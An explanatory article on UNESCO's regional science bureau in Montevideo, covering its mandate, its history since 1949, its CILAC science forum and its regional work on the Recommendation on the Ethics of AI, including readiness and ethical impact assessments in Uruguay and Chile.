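# The UNESCO Regional Bureau for Sciences in Montevideo: history, mandate and work on AI ethics

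## What is the UNESCO office in Montevideo, and what is it responsible for?

The UNESCO office in Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, is the organisation's regional bureau for the sciences in Latin America and the Caribbean. It also represents UNESCO as a whole in part of South America. The office dates from January 1949. Since 2021 its staff have coordinated much of the region's work on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is not legally binding.

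UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is the UN agency for cooperation in education, science, culture and communication. It has 194 member states, whose delegates meet every two years as the General Conference to set the programme and budget. A secretariat headquartered in Paris and led by a director-general carries out the programme. Its programme sectors do most of the substantive work, each under an assistant director-general. The sectors are Education, Natural Sciences, Social and Human Sciences, Culture, and Communication and Information.

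UNESCO's field offices do its work in the member states. A volunteer at UNESCO's Caribbean office described the job as carrying out programmes and reporting on conditions in the countries covered (United Nations, 2025). This requires regular contact with governments, educational institutions, civil society, entrepreneurs and the press.

### Two functions and several supervisors

The UNESCO office in Montevideo has a "dual function" as a regional bureau for the sciences and a cluster office, according to UNESCO's 2021 vacancy notice for the post of director.

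A regional bureau leads one of UNESCO's fields of work for a whole region. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the Montevideo office leads the sciences, Santiago de Chile leads education and Havana leads culture. A cluster office represents all of UNESCO's fields in a small group of countries. Montevideo is both, so it can be involved in a groundwater project in Central America because of the subject, and in a school project in Paraguay because of the location. An undated article by the trade outlet Travel2latam, *Inter-institutional team of the government of Paraguay works to promote projects*, describes an example of the cluster work. The director visited Paraguay and met the ministers of tourism, education and culture to review their joint work with UNESCO and propose more of it.

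With two functions come several lines of authority, all of them under the director-general:

- The assistant director-general for Priority Africa and External Relations directly supervises the general running of the office and the director's work as UNESCO's representative. The director's post belongs to this sector.
- The assistant director-general for the sciences supervises the content of the office's work as a regional bureau.
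- The heads of the other programme sectors have a weaker hold. On cluster matters the director works "in close consultation" with them, and the notice gives them no power of supervision.

Natural Sciences is thus the only programme sector with authority over the director, and science is the only field in which the notice gives the office a region-wide role. Ethics belongs to the Social and Human Sciences Sector, so on paper, at least in 2021, the office handled it for its own cluster. The job description does not establish a region-wide role in AI ethics.

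The same split applies to staff below the director. In 2024 UNESCO advertised for a science officer in Montevideo, a post open only to Uruguayans. According to the notice, *National Professional Officer (Natural Sciences)*, the officer works under the overall authority of the assistant director-general for the natural sciences and is directly supervised by the director in Montevideo. Divisions at headquarters add technical guidance.

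### Which countries, and under what name

The 2021 notice lists five countries in the cluster: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay. The director represented UNESCO only in Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay, because Brazil and Chile have their own UNESCO offices. Brazil's is in Brasília. The education bureau in Santiago has also served as the office for Chile since May 2009, according to *UNESCO Regional Bureau for Education in Latin America and the Caribbean*, an entry in the yearbook of the Union of International Associations.

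By April 2024, when applications for the science officer's post closed, UNESCO listed the countries served as Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. It had removed Chile from the earlier list and added Bolivia and Peru. In the job notice, UNESCO doesn't explain the change or specify in which of the six countries the director is also its representative. The later list is the better guide to which countries the office serves now, but it is more than two years old and UNESCO may have changed the group since.

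The office's name also varies. The 2021 notice uses "UNESCO Regional Bureau for Sciences in Latin America and the Caribbean", and UIA's *UNESCO Office, Montevideo* gives nearly the same name, with the Spanish acronym ORCYT. Recent agreements with the Uruguayan state use a shorter form. In a draft agreement that Presidencia de Uruguay (2026) attached to a resolution of July 2026, the director's signature block reads "Oficina Regional de UNESCO en Montevideo" (UNESCO Regional Office in Montevideo). A resolution from Presidencia de Uruguay in December 2025 has almost the same wording. This is evidence of the name the office uses in practice, but it does not establish whether UNESCO has formally dropped "sciences" from the title. The short form may only be a convenience.

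### Director, staff and money

As of July 2026, the director is Ernesto Fernández Polcuch. The draft agreement lists him as director, and he signed a newspaper article the same month with his counterpart in Havana, *Dar forma a una IA para las personas* (Fernández Polcuch and Lemaistre, 2026). According to a speaker's biography, *Mr Ernesto Fernández Polcuch* (World Science Forum, 2019), he earned a master's degree in science, technology and society from the National University of Quilmes in Argentina and later headed UNESCO's section for science policy and partnerships. His work there included managing the UNESCO Science Report and a global observatory of the policy instruments that governments use to steer research.

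Neither vacancy notice gives the office's total staff or budget. The science team described in the 2024 notice includes the advertised post, with a starting salary of about $109,820 a year, one or more senior specialists in the natural sciences, and a regional specialist for water. The new officer also had to help raise money by writing concept notes for "extra-budgetary" funding, which governments and other donors give for particular projects on top of UNESCO's regular budget. A regular-budget figure alone would therefore probably understate what the office has to spend.

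UNESCO changed leadership in late 2025. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Unesco pode exercer papel "moderador" no debate sobre IA, afirma diretor* (2026), the new director-general, an Egyptian, arrived a few weeks before he sent the Pope an invitation that December. The Uruguayan agreement of July 2026 shows that the Montevideo office kept its regional title under him, but not whether its budget or group of countries changed.

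### The science programmes

The 2024 notice describes a coordinator's job rather than a researcher's. The officer designs projects, monitors their budgets, advises governments, and looks for partners in other UN agencies and in scientific institutions.

A regional specialist in water works for the Intergovernmental Hydrological Programme, UNESCO's programme for water research and management. Many of the partners that UIA lists for the office are water organizations, including centres for water in cities, in arid zones and on Caribbean islands, and the intergovernmental committee for the Río de la Plata basin. A regional office is useful in this field because rivers and aquifers in South America cross national borders.

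In ecology, the office works mainly through the Man and the Biosphere Programme. The programme's biosphere reserves are areas where governments try to combine conservation with the livelihoods of the people who live there. Some of the office's publications on these reserves are quite technical, such as a 305-page volume with maps on invasive species (Schüttler and Karez, 2009). Its earth sciences work includes geoparks, which are areas of geological importance, and links with a seismology centre for South America. The science officer is also responsible for local and indigenous knowledge, meaning what communities know about their environment from long experience.

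The basic sciences are fields such as physics and biology, studied without an immediate application in mind. In this area, the yearbook entry lists ties to the Latin American Centre for Physics, a network of biologists, and international organisations for brain and cell research. The entry is undated and partly historical. One listed partner, the International Council for Science, merged into a new body in 2018.

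The remaining area is science, technology and innovation policy, which covers how governments fund research, train researchers and use the results. The office's largest public event is part of this work.

### CILAC, the regional science forum

CILAC is a conference on science policy for Latin America and the Caribbean that also runs online events and issues publications between its meetings. Its Spanish name, *Foro Abierto de Ciencias*, means an open forum on the sciences. English versions such as "Open Science Forum" can wrongly suggest that it deals only with open science, the movement to make research freely available, which is one of its topics.

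UNESCO leads the forum. CILAC's home page, *Foro Abierto de Ciencias de Latinoamérica y Caribe*, lists partners including the Inter-American Development Bank, the UN's economic commission for the region (CEPAL) and the Montevideo Group of universities. CILAC announced the launch in February 2016 with UNESCO's deputy director-general and the mayor of Montevideo in attendance, and the city hosted the first edition that year. Later editions were held in Panama City in October 2018, Buenos Aires in 2021 and Colombia in 2024. As of November 2025, Guillermo Anlló coordinates the forum.

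Outside institutions supply part of the programme. For the 2026 edition the organisers opened a public call, with a deadline of 15 June, under which an institution or a group of institutions could offer to run a session of up to 75 minutes or a side event. CILAC's *Call for proposals* set four preferred themes:

- relations between universities and society
- green innovation
- regional governance and territorial agendas in science policy
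- the impact of AI on research and development

The people who come are ministers and officials, scientists, university leaders, business people, journalists, and students or other young people. Bringing these groups together is much of the purpose, since a researcher with a finding about water policy, for example, can present it to the officials who would have to act on it.

Between forums, CILAC publishes reports and holds online discussions, often pairing the two. For example, UNESCO and CILAC published a report on neurotechnologies, devices that record or alter brain activity, by Roberto Andorno, a specialist in biomedical law at the University of Zurich. The report examines what these devices mean for human rights in the region and proposes ways to regulate them. CILAC then held an online meeting on the report, where Andorno discussed the proposals with UNESCO's head of bioethics and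 a Chilean academic. Other recent subjects include trust in science, quantum science, science diplomacy and the use of AI in public administration.

CILAC reports more than 16,000 participants across the editions in Montevideo, Panama City and Buenos Aires, more than 420 activities since 2016, at least 26 policy documents and over 35,000 participants in the online discussions. The Colombian edition drew more than 3,300 people, according to CILAC (2026), well below the average of over 5,000 for the previous three. The drop is hard to interpret because the totals do not separate people who attended in person from those who watched online. All of these figures measure attendance and output. They do not show whether any government changed a policy because of the forum, which is harder to establish and is presumably what matters.

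The fifth edition, marking the forum's tenth anniversary, was due in Brasília from 24 to 26 November 2026, with the motto "Ciencia que resuelve", roughly "science that solves problems". CILAC (2026) planned it jointly with a CEPAL conference of the region's science authorities and Brazil's national science and technology week. Both of these began on schedule on 24 November. Sanabia (2026), in *Brasil propone fortalecer cooperación científica latinoamericana*, reported on the opening of the CEPAL conference in Brasília, and Jornal de Brasília's *Semana Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia começa com programação gratuita na Esplanada* (2026) covered the start of the science week. The forum therefore very probably took place as well, but this is an inference, because Sanabia's report does not mention CILAC.

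The same report contains a hint that the joint planning covered more than the city and date. At the CEPAL opening, Brazil's science minister, Luciana Santos, listed priorities for regional cooperation: links between universities and companies, stronger governance of science, research spread more evenly across territories, the use of AI, and green innovation. CILAC's four themes match that list almost item for item, and both name the same three components of green innovation: the bioeconomy, decarbonisation and the energy transition. Someone evidently coordinated the agendas, but the overlap doesn't establish whether the ideas came from UNESCO, CEPAL or the Brazilian government, which was hosting all three events and taking over the presidency of the CEPAL conference.

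## How did a science cooperation centre become the regional bureau?

The Montevideo office grew out of a plan to change how scientists in different countries worked together after the Second World War. Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biologist, devised the plan. Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general, recruited him in April 1946 to head the new Natural Sciences Department. *Le Département des Sciences naturelles de l'UNESCO et les scientifiques latino-américains* (Petitjean, 2009) traces the plan and the office's first years using archives in Paris, Rio de Janeiro, Washington and elsewhere. Petitjean clearly sympathises with Needham's side, so his judgements of its opponents call for some caution.

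### Needham's periphery principle

From late 1942, Needham ran the Sino-British Science Cooperation Office in China. By his own account, it spent only a third of its effort on war science and the rest on pure science and applications in farming and industry. His staff brought in equipment and books and sent Chinese research papers to readers in the West.

Needham drew on this experience in his plans for UNESCO. Before the war, scientists had cooperated largely through international unions, each devoted to one discipline. The unions worked across many countries and ran their own affairs, but had little money or staff. Wartime liaison offices like Needham's covered every discipline and had government money, but each linked only two countries and suffered from delays and bureaucratic control. Needham wanted UNESCO to cover all the sciences and many countries, with governments funding the work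 and scientists free to run it.

Needham also argued that UNESCO should turn first to the countries that most needed to develop research and its applications, so as to narrow the gaps between regions. He called this the "periphery principle". Many European and American scientists assumed that cooperation would happen without help, because everyone in a field already knew everyone else. Needham replied that world science looked very different from Peru, Java or Iran.

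The member states accepted at least part of this. According to Ramírez Díaz's *Bases de la institucionalización de la ciencia en América Latina* (2020), their first General Conference authorised the director-general to set up science cooperation centres, beginning with the regions farthest from the main centres of science and technology.

### An office on paper in Rio and Manaus

UNESCO created its first science cooperation office for Latin America in Rio de Janeiro in 1947, but Petitjean found that it existed only on paper. UNESCO was giving priority to a bigger project in the region, an international research institute for the Amazon, which Paulo Carneiro had proposed on Brazil's behalf in May 1946. John Corner was both the institute's secretary and the director of the science cooperation office.

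In April 1948 a conference in Iquitos, Peru, adopted a convention to create the institute and chose the Brazilian city of Manaus as its seat. The science cooperation office also moved to Manaus, again only on paper.

The institute was already in trouble by then. English-speaking and northern European governments wanted UNESCO to save money. The United States also disliked UNESCO being active in Latin America, where it thought the Pan-American agencies should be the only international bodies. Huxley therefore settled for a compromise in which UNESCO paid for the Iquitos conference and three field missions in 1948, and promised nothing for 1949. In Brazil, the former president Artur Bernardes led a campaign against the institute, calling it a way for the great powers to take the Amazon, although the proposal had come from Brazil. The Brazilian Congress never ratified the convention, and the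 institute disappeared after the three missions.

Historians disagree about why the project failed. Petitjean thinks that Brazilian nationalists and the United States shared an interest in stopping it, and that UNESCO also damaged it by pulling back on funding. He acknowledges that the historians Marcos Chor Maio and Magali Romero Sá disagree. They argue that UNESCO brought the project in from outside and that it had few ties to Brazilian scientists. If they are right, a new office would need closer ties with the region's scientists, which its founders tried to build.

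### The 1948 conference and the move to Montevideo

At the General Conference in Mexico City in November 1947, the Latin American delegations proposed a meeting of experts on how to develop science in their region. The five-day meeting took place in Montevideo in September 1948. Petitjean calls it the first scientific conference UNESCO held in the "periphery".

Seven Latin American countries sent delegates, including the Argentine physiologist Bernardo Houssay, but Mexico had no representative. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Smithsonian Institution sent observers. The Argentine, Brazilian and Uruguayan delegates were working scientists, but some of the others were diplomats already posted in Montevideo. Petitjean concludes that few scientists really took part and that UNESCO's aim was probably more political than scientific.

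The participants presented few results and mainly discussed how to organise research. They formed committees on bibliographies, symposia, fellowships and full-time research posts, which Brazilian scientists in particular regarded as essential. They also asked for public research funds like the one the state of São Paulo had just created, and in their final declaration they defended researchers' freedom from outside pressure. Two of their proposals soon led to further conferences, on high-altitude biology in Peru in 1949 and on techniques in physics in São Paulo in 1952.

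A new regional centre in Montevideo was also set up at the conference, replacing one that had existed only on paper. The participants wanted its staff to deal directly with scientists and scientific institutions, without having to go through governments' diplomatic channels. This advice caused a dispute within two years.

Petitjean doesn't explain why UNESCO chose Montevideo for the centre. UNESCO may have preferred a site outside Brazil because Brazilians were quarrelling over the Amazon institute, but this is a guess.

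The centre opened in January 1949, after Needham and Huxley, who had planned it, had both left their posts. The first director was Ángel Establier, a Spanish biochemist in exile because he had supported the Republic. From 1931 to 1940 he was responsible for the natural sciences at the International Institute of Intellectual Cooperation, which UNESCO later replaced. In 1947 and 1948 he managed UNESCO's cooperation with the international scientific unions. His assistant in Montevideo was Nestor Cacciapuoti, an Italian physicist who had been secretary of the 1948 conference. Establier directed the centre until 1954 and again from 1960 to 1964.

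### The dispute with Brazil's national commission

Establier followed the conference's advice and dealt with scientists directly. In Brazil this brought him into conflict with IBECC, the country's national commission for UNESCO. Member states set up national commissions to link UNESCO with their own institutions. IBECC belonged to the Brazilian foreign ministry, and it distributed UNESCO's publications, passed on its surveys and tried to carry out its initiatives.

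IBECC's president, Levi Carneiro, wrote to Establier and to the new director-general, Jaime Torres Bodet, in February and April 1950. He argued that UNESCO's founding convention allowed the organisation to act in Brazil only through IBECC. Establier was instead deciding for himself which Brazilians received book vouchers, journals and invitations. Levi Carneiro considered this a violation of national sovereignty. He also thought it imprudent, because he believed such conduct had provoked the nationalist reaction that defeated the Amazon institute. Establier promised to inform him of the most important matters, but Levi Carneiro complained that Establier alone still decided what was important and that the centre had still told him nothing.

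Scientists' criticism of IBECC came mainly from the Brazilian Society for the Progress of Science (SBPC), founded in June 1948. Many researchers thought IBECC was too close to the diplomats and had too many Rio notables with little connection to scientific work. The SBPC argued that IBECC, as it stood, hindered relations between UNESCO and Brazilian researchers, and it published an appeal for reform that would give "active" scientists a majority in IBECC. In March 1950 Establier came to Brazil to meet scientists and gather material for a directory of the region's scientific institutions. He asked the scientists to help colleagues in less developed countries, and research centres in Brazil got their own correspondents for the Montevideo office.

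Petitjean presents the conflict as a result of this visit, but the first letters he cites date from 23 and 24 February, so it must have begun earlier. He also tends to side with the scientists, but Levi Carneiro reasonably complained that an international official was distributing benefits in Brazil without telling the body that the Brazilian government had put in charge of relations with UNESCO. The advice of the 1948 conference doesn't resolve this complaint, because a meeting of experts could not settle what UNESCO's convention required. But a commission with few working scientists was badly placed to know which laboratory needed which journal.

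Petitjean reports no formal ruling from Torres Bodet. Paulo Carneiro, by then an important member of UNESCO's executive board, defended its work to IBECC. Direct contact with the scientists also seems to have continued through the year. In November 1950 the mathematician Oscar Dodera, a scientific adviser to UNESCO, opened the SBPC's annual meeting with a lecture on UNESCO and the Montevideo centre.

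### What the early office did

The office's register of scientists and institutions grew quickly to more than 15,000 entries by 1952, with details of each one's field of work, according to Physics Today's *Unesco in Latin America* (1952). The staff also wrote brochures on the state of the sciences in Latin America and mailed them regularly to more than 1,000 institutions and individuals. This helped researchers, who might otherwise have had no easy way to find out who worked on the same subject in another Latin American country.

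The office had a small staff. In 1952 it had three science specialists, who were available to governments as well as scientists. Physics Today's *Latin America* (1953) gives a total staff of twelve under Establier. The larger figure may include support staff, or the office may have grown. The same article divides the office's work into three categories: coordinating and developing research, teaching and spreading science, and scientific documentation.

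These figures come from reports that the US National Commission for UNESCO distributed in the United States. One was the office's own account of its year, *UNESCO Science Cooperation Office for Latin America, report of activities during 1952* (1953), which the library catalogue attributes to the State Department. A few years earlier, the State Department had opposed the Amazon institute and resisted a UNESCO centre in Havana. As a general explanation for such a change, Petitjean argues that the United States came to dominate UNESCO in the 1950s and that the science programme became an aid to economic development on the American model.

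The evidence for this from Montevideo is mixed. The 1952 article describes the office alongside 35 technical specialists whom UNESCO had sent to help Latin American governments plan national development. But the office's own work on research, teaching and documentation was still close to what Needham had wanted. Neither article indicates how much scientists used the register.

### From cooperation centre to regional bureau

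In 1954 UNESCO held the eighth session of its General Conference in Montevideo, and Establier was the key organiser. (Petitjean mistakenly calls it the sixth session.) The conference was important for the city, but the office kept the same title for at least another ten years.

Later changes of name are hard to date. The names turn up on title pages, letterheads and agreements, which prove that UNESCO was using a name at a certain time but not when it adopted it:

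- In 1964 the office was still the "Centro de Cooperación Científica para América Latina", or Centre for Scientific Cooperation for Latin America. It published UNESCO's *Scientific institutions and scientists in Latin America* (1964) under this name. The title suggests that the staff were still doing the kind of directory work that Establier had begun.
- In the first half of the 1990s UNESCO made an agreement with the government of Uruguay in which the office appears as the Regional Office for Science and Technology for Latin America and the Caribbean, the title behind the acronym ORCYT.
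- In November 2008 the letterhead was "Oficina Regional de Ciencia para América Latina y el Caribe". A UNESCO consultant used it to write to Argentina's science ministry on behalf of the director, Jorge Grandi, and the letter, UNESCO (2008), has no mention of technology in the office's name.
- In December 2019 the Spanish title had "Ciencias" in the plural, as in the present English name, Regional Bureau for Sciences.

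UNESCO thus replaced "cooperation centre" with "regional office" between 1964 and the early 1990s, and had dropped "technology" by November 2008. Neither Petitjean nor UIA gives an exact date or a reason for either change. Petitjean refers readers to a chapter by Jürgen Hillig in *Sixty Years of Science at UNESCO* (2006) for the history of the field science offices, and that chapter is probably the best place to look for the dates and reasons.

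Old names also remained in use after the official title changed. Petitjean still gave ORCYT as the current name in 2009, after consulting a history of the centre on UNESCO's website that July. UIA attaches the same acronym to the present name, even though its last letters stand for "and technology", which the present name omits. The archive number of Schüttler and Karez's 2009 volume on invasive species begins with LASCO, for Latin American Science Cooperation Office. A single document that uses an old name is therefore weak evidence of the official title in that year.

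The difference between "office" and "bureau" may mean even less. Both are translations of the Spanish *oficina*, and the Spanish title has been "Oficina Regional" since at least the early 1990s, so the change in English could be a translator's choice, with no change in the office's rank. The plain form "UNESCO Office in Montevideo" isn't new. Federico Mayor, director-general from 1987 to 1999, used it in *Director of the UNESCO Office in Montevideo (Uruguay)*, a note about the post. This makes it more likely that Uruguay's recent agreements use the short name just for convenience.

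The office had a regional role in science from the day it opened, so the new titles did not create that role. Becoming a cluster office as well was probably a larger change than the new titles. By 2006 UNESCO had a decentralisation plan that divided its field network into cluster offices, national offices, regional bureaux and liaison offices. Montevideo's present dual function fits that plan, but this does not establish when the office took on its cluster or whether the reform was connected to its name.

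The office continued its original work of connecting scientists as its name changed. UIA says it played an important part in setting up a network of the region's scientific networks, but does not give a date.

### Was it UNESCO's first science cooperation centre?

The office celebrated its 70th anniversary on 2 and 3 December 2019, counting from 1949 in Montevideo rather than 1947 in Rio. The programme, UNESCO (2019), lists a session on the leadership of the future, with the then director-general, Audrey Azoulay, among the speakers, and a prize ceremony for scientists from the region.

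The choice of date affects the claim, sometimes made in descriptions of the office, that it was the first UNESCO centre for scientific cooperation in the world. *The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organisation Uruguay*, a profile on the aid-industry website DevelopmentAid, makes this claim and dates the centre to 1949. The profile also wrongly places the 1947 General Conference, held in Mexico City, in Rio de Janeiro.

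The claim doesn't fit the dates in Petitjean, who relies on a UNESCO publication of 1950 and on Hillig's chapter. UNESCO set up offices for Egypt, China and Latin America in 1947 and another in India in 1948, so at least three others came before Montevideo. Counting from the Rio office doesn't make the claim true, because the Egypt and China offices date from the same year and the Rio office was not operating. The claim could still be true if the offices for Egypt, China and India had also existed only on paper, but Petitjean reports this only of the Latin American one.

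It is safer to call Montevideo the first of UNESCO's science cooperation offices to function in Latin America than the oldest surviving one anywhere. DevelopmentAid's list of UNESCO offices includes a regional bureau for sciences in Egypt, which may well descend from the office of 1947.

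## How did a science office come to work on the ethics of AI?

The Montevideo office began working on ethics in 2008, when it became the base of UNESCO's bioethics programme for Latin America and the Caribbean, previously run from Mexico. Bioethics covers moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as whether companies may run drug trials in poor countries under weaker rules than at home. UNESCO's member states adopted a text on AI in 2021. Judging by the posts and dates, the office's work on AI probably grew out of the bioethics programme.

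### Bioethics in a science office

UNESCO set up a bioethics programme and an international committee of experts in 1993. Vidal (2013), a doctor who was then the regional specialist for bioethics and the ethics of science in Montevideo, recounts the programme's history in *Veinte años de Bioética en la UNESCO y diez años de Redbioética*. She writes that UNESCO deliberately put bioethics in its Social and Human Sciences Sector so that ethics would stay close to the sciences but keep a critical distance from them. That distance is fairly small in Montevideo, because the ethics specialist works in an office whose director answers partly to the natural sciences sector.

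The regional work began in Mexico in 2000 under Alya Saada, UNESCO's regional adviser for the social and human sciences. After exploratory meetings in Havana, Brasília and Mexico City, she and other specialists founded a network of bioethicists, Redbioética UNESCO, in Cancún in 2003. Vidal dates the founding to March, but Penchaszadeh (2013) dates it to April and gives the Mexican geneticist José María Cantú equal credit for the initiative.

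According to Redbioética UNESCO (2018), UNESCO backed the network first through its Mexico office and then through the social and human sciences staff in Montevideo, and the ethics division in Paris took part throughout. Vidal was also executive coordinator of the network's board. The Montevideo programme supported the network's journal, as Redbioética UNESCO's *Call for papers* for a 2019 issue acknowledges, so in practice the office did much of the work of a secretariat.

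Many of the network's members thought the bioethics they had learned from the United States and Britain left out poverty. The Brazilian bioethicist Volnei Garrafa distinguished "emerging" problems, which come with new technology, from "persistent" ones such as exclusion and unequal access to care. UNESCO's later text on AI shows a similar concern in its many provisions on countries with little data, money or infrastructure.

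The programme also gave the office practice in promoting a non-binding international text, the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights of 2005. Staff helped governments set up national bioethics committees and helped universities teach the declaration's principles, with modest results. Vidal counted nine countries in the region with a national committee, and thought that few committees had the breadth and independence UNESCO recommended. She also cites a 2010 study by Andruet, who found that the declaration had little influence on national laws. Andruet thought that where legislators were more active, it was usually because of a few well-placed individuals or academic groups. Lawmaking on AI could easily depend on such people and groups too.

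### What the Recommendation asks of governments

In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference instructed the director-general to prepare an international standard on the ethics of AI. COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, produced a preliminary study that year. The General Conference adopted the standard, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 23 November 2021.

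The drafters wrote about systems that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. They chose not to give a single definition of AI, because they expected any definition to go out of date. They covered the whole life of a system, from research to dismantling.

The Recommendation moves from the general to the specific. It begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful and just societies. Ten principles make these more concrete, among them proportionality, fairness, privacy, human oversight and transparency. Eleven policy areas then cover what governments should do about data, education, health, jobs and other matters. Much of this is broad, but some provisions are specific enough to check:

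- No one should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.
- People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a staff member who can correct it.
- As a rule, humans should make life-and-death decisions.
- Governments should not give AI systems legal personality, so that a person or organisation is always responsible for what a system does.
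- Users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine, and to ask for a human.

The member states recommended that each of them apply the text "on a voluntary basis". A government that ignores it breaks no treaty, and UNESCO cannot penalize it. Governments also monitor their own progress, using methods UNESCO offers. They are still bound by human rights law, but under separate treaties. The Recommendation's practical effect therefore depends on whether governments write it into their own laws and procedures. Many will need help with this, and UNESCO promised a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for AI systems.

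### How the work reached Montevideo

In the Recommendation, the member states gave the job of developing these methods to UNESCO as a whole. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is more specific, stating that field offices deliver the assessments and that the team in each country should ideally include a social and human sciences specialist from a regional field office. In Latin America and the Caribbean, UNESCO's social and human sciences sector had its regional ethics programme in Montevideo.

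The AI role thus appears to have grown from existing posts. This is an inference, and an internal decision may have assigned the role to Montevideo. But the posts are enough to explain it, because a headquarters official looking for the region's ethics specialist would have called Montevideo even without such a decision.

Eleonora Lamm's position in the office is the clearest of any staff member's. In June 2023 she was head of social and human sciences at UNESCO's regional office, according to the Government of Uruguay's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"*. CILAC lists her as acting regional specialist in its announcement of the online meeting on neurotechnologies, which she moderated. Andrés Morales has also been a regional specialist for the sector.

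Two other people have held posts specifically for AI. Natalia González Alarcón worked on AI ethics for the region in 2024, and Gisselle Burbano was head of AI ethics for Latin America in 2026. Their titles mention only the region, so it's unclear whether either was based in Montevideo. The posts suggest that AI had become too much work for a general ethics specialist.

### How a readiness assessment works

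A readiness assessment examines a country's laws, institutions and skills. UNESCO's secretariat drafted the method, more than twenty outside experts helped refine it, and UNESCO launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022. The questionnaire has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of what the team looks for |
|---|---|
| Legal | Data protection law, rules for buying AI, a budget for the national AI strategy |
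| Social and cultural | Inclusion, public trust, environmental policy |
| Scientific and educational | Research spending, AI specialists, teaching about AI |
| Economic | Labour markets, investment |
| Technical | Gaps in internet access, distance to the nearest data centre |

UNESCO provides a model plan, which each country can adapt to its circumstances and budget:

1. UNESCO chooses a country in consultation with its field offices, or a government asks for an assessment.
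2. The field office secures support from senior politicians and forms a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups.
3. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the team and puts its answers together. A staff member in Paris supports them.
4. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and they agree on a timetable.
5. The team answers the questionnaire, taking some of the figures from public databases. A workshop halfway through can deal with missing information.
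6. The team presents a draft report to a wider group and collects comments. UNESCO also introduces the ethical impact assessment at this workshop.
7. UNESCO publishes the final report with a roadmap, which sets out the institutions and rules that the country should create or improve. The government can ask for another assessment later.

One strength of the method is that the team has to check more than whether a law or strategy exists. If a country has an AI strategy, for example, the team also asks whether the strategy has a budget, who is carrying it out and whether anyone has evaluated it. This makes it harder for a government to get credit for a document that nobody uses.

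The government helps to assess itself, which is a weakness. Its officials sit on the team, and UNESCO wants political support partly because the team may need data that only ministries hold. The consultant and the civil society members are the main protection against a flattering report. UNESCO also avoids ranking countries, which probably makes governments more willing to take part but puts less pressure on them afterwards. Ministers from the region seem to like the method, and praised its usefulness in the *Montevideo Declaration* (2024).

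### How an ethical impact assessment works

An ethical impact assessment covers one AI system, such as software that a welfare ministry wants to use to flag suspicious benefit claims. UNESCO launched its tool for this alongside the readiness assessment. The Recommendation already includes the main stages of an ethical impact assessment but spreads them over several policy areas.

The ministry would first ask whether it should use AI for this task. If so, it would choose a method proportionate to the aim, which might mean a simpler system than the one on offer. It would then work out who could be harmed, especially among poor and marginalised people, and examine the effects on privacy, jobs and the environment. If using the system would violate the state's human rights obligations, the assessment should end with a ban on its use.

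A system that might threaten human rights also needs broad testing before release, if necessary under real conditions. In this example, testers could check whether the software wrongly flags claimants from one district more often than those from others. Outside reviewers should examine the system, and citizens should be able to take part. After the launch, the ministry would keep monitoring the algorithm, the data and the people who run the system. Governments can also consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer to oversee these steps.

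The ministry should open its assessment to the public "where appropriate", but without a national law it decides for itself when that is, which leaves a fairly obvious gap in the process. The member states recognised the need for such a law and recommended that governments adopt rules for these assessments, especially for public authorities, but this recommendation is also voluntary.

### Uruguay's assessment

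Uruguay had an AI policy before UNESCO brought its method there. In 2020 the country's digital government agency, Agesic, adopted a strategy for using AI in public administration. The Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030* describes what followed.

In 2023 Uruguay "adhered" to the Recommendation and began its readiness assessment. The General Conference had already adopted the text for the whole organisation in 2021, so "adhered" probably means that Uruguay made a political commitment to apply it.

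In June 2023 Agesic also began revising the 2020 strategy. Lamm spoke at the opening of the public discussions on 28 June, along with the head of Agesic and an executive from the development bank CAF. UNESCO staff were among the moderators and rapporteurs. Two days later Carolina Aguerre, the consultant UNESCO had hired to support the readiness assessment, took part in another session, according to the Government of Uruguay. The assessment and the new strategy therefore developed at the same time, and some of the same people worked on both.

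In November 2023 the Uruguayan parliament passed a law that required Agesic to design a national strategy for the public and private sectors, based on international standards. Agesic sent parliament its advice on regulating AI in June 2024. The final readiness report came out that October, and Agesic then completed the strategy with contributions from more than 300 people and technical help from UNESCO and CAF.

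Most of the strategy's ten guiding principles, including non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and accountability, have a close counterpart in the Recommendation. Uruguay added separate principles on strengthening democracy and on responsible innovation. Human oversight is a principle in the Recommendation but not a separate one in Uruguay's list. Like the Recommendation, the Uruguayan principles create no new legal obligations.

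It is hard to tell how much of this came from UNESCO. Uruguay also joined the OECD's recommendation on AI in 2024 and was an observer on the Council of Europe committee that wrote a binding AI treaty, so it had several sources for similar principles. The revision of the strategy began more than a year before the readiness report was published, so the published report can't have prompted it. If UNESCO had an influence, it probably came mostly through Lamm, Aguerre and their colleagues during the discussions.

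Chile was the first country to complete an assessment, reported in UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), and did so before updating its AI policy. Foresight Consulting (2024), which gathered the information with the science ministry, describes three stages: a diagnosis of the national situation, a roadmap, and recommendations for the national AI strategy. On 2 May 2024 the government presented the updated policy, an action plan and an AI bill.

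UNESCO (2024) credits its own recommendations for all three. This is plausible for the policy, because the assessment was done partly to update it. The bill is weaker evidence of an effect, because it was only a proposal at that point.

### Montevideo, Paris and the other offices

UNESCO's reports and announcements usually credit the organisation as a whole, which makes it easy to overstate Montevideo's role. Paris headquarters developed both methods and runs the online observatory that publishes the results. It also takes a direct part in the work in some countries. Gabriela Ramos, then assistant director-general for the social and human sciences, presented Mexico's assessment in the Mexican Senate in July 2024. More than 250 people contributed to that assessment, which relied on a national AI alliance and a Mexican research centre, according to UNESCO (2024).

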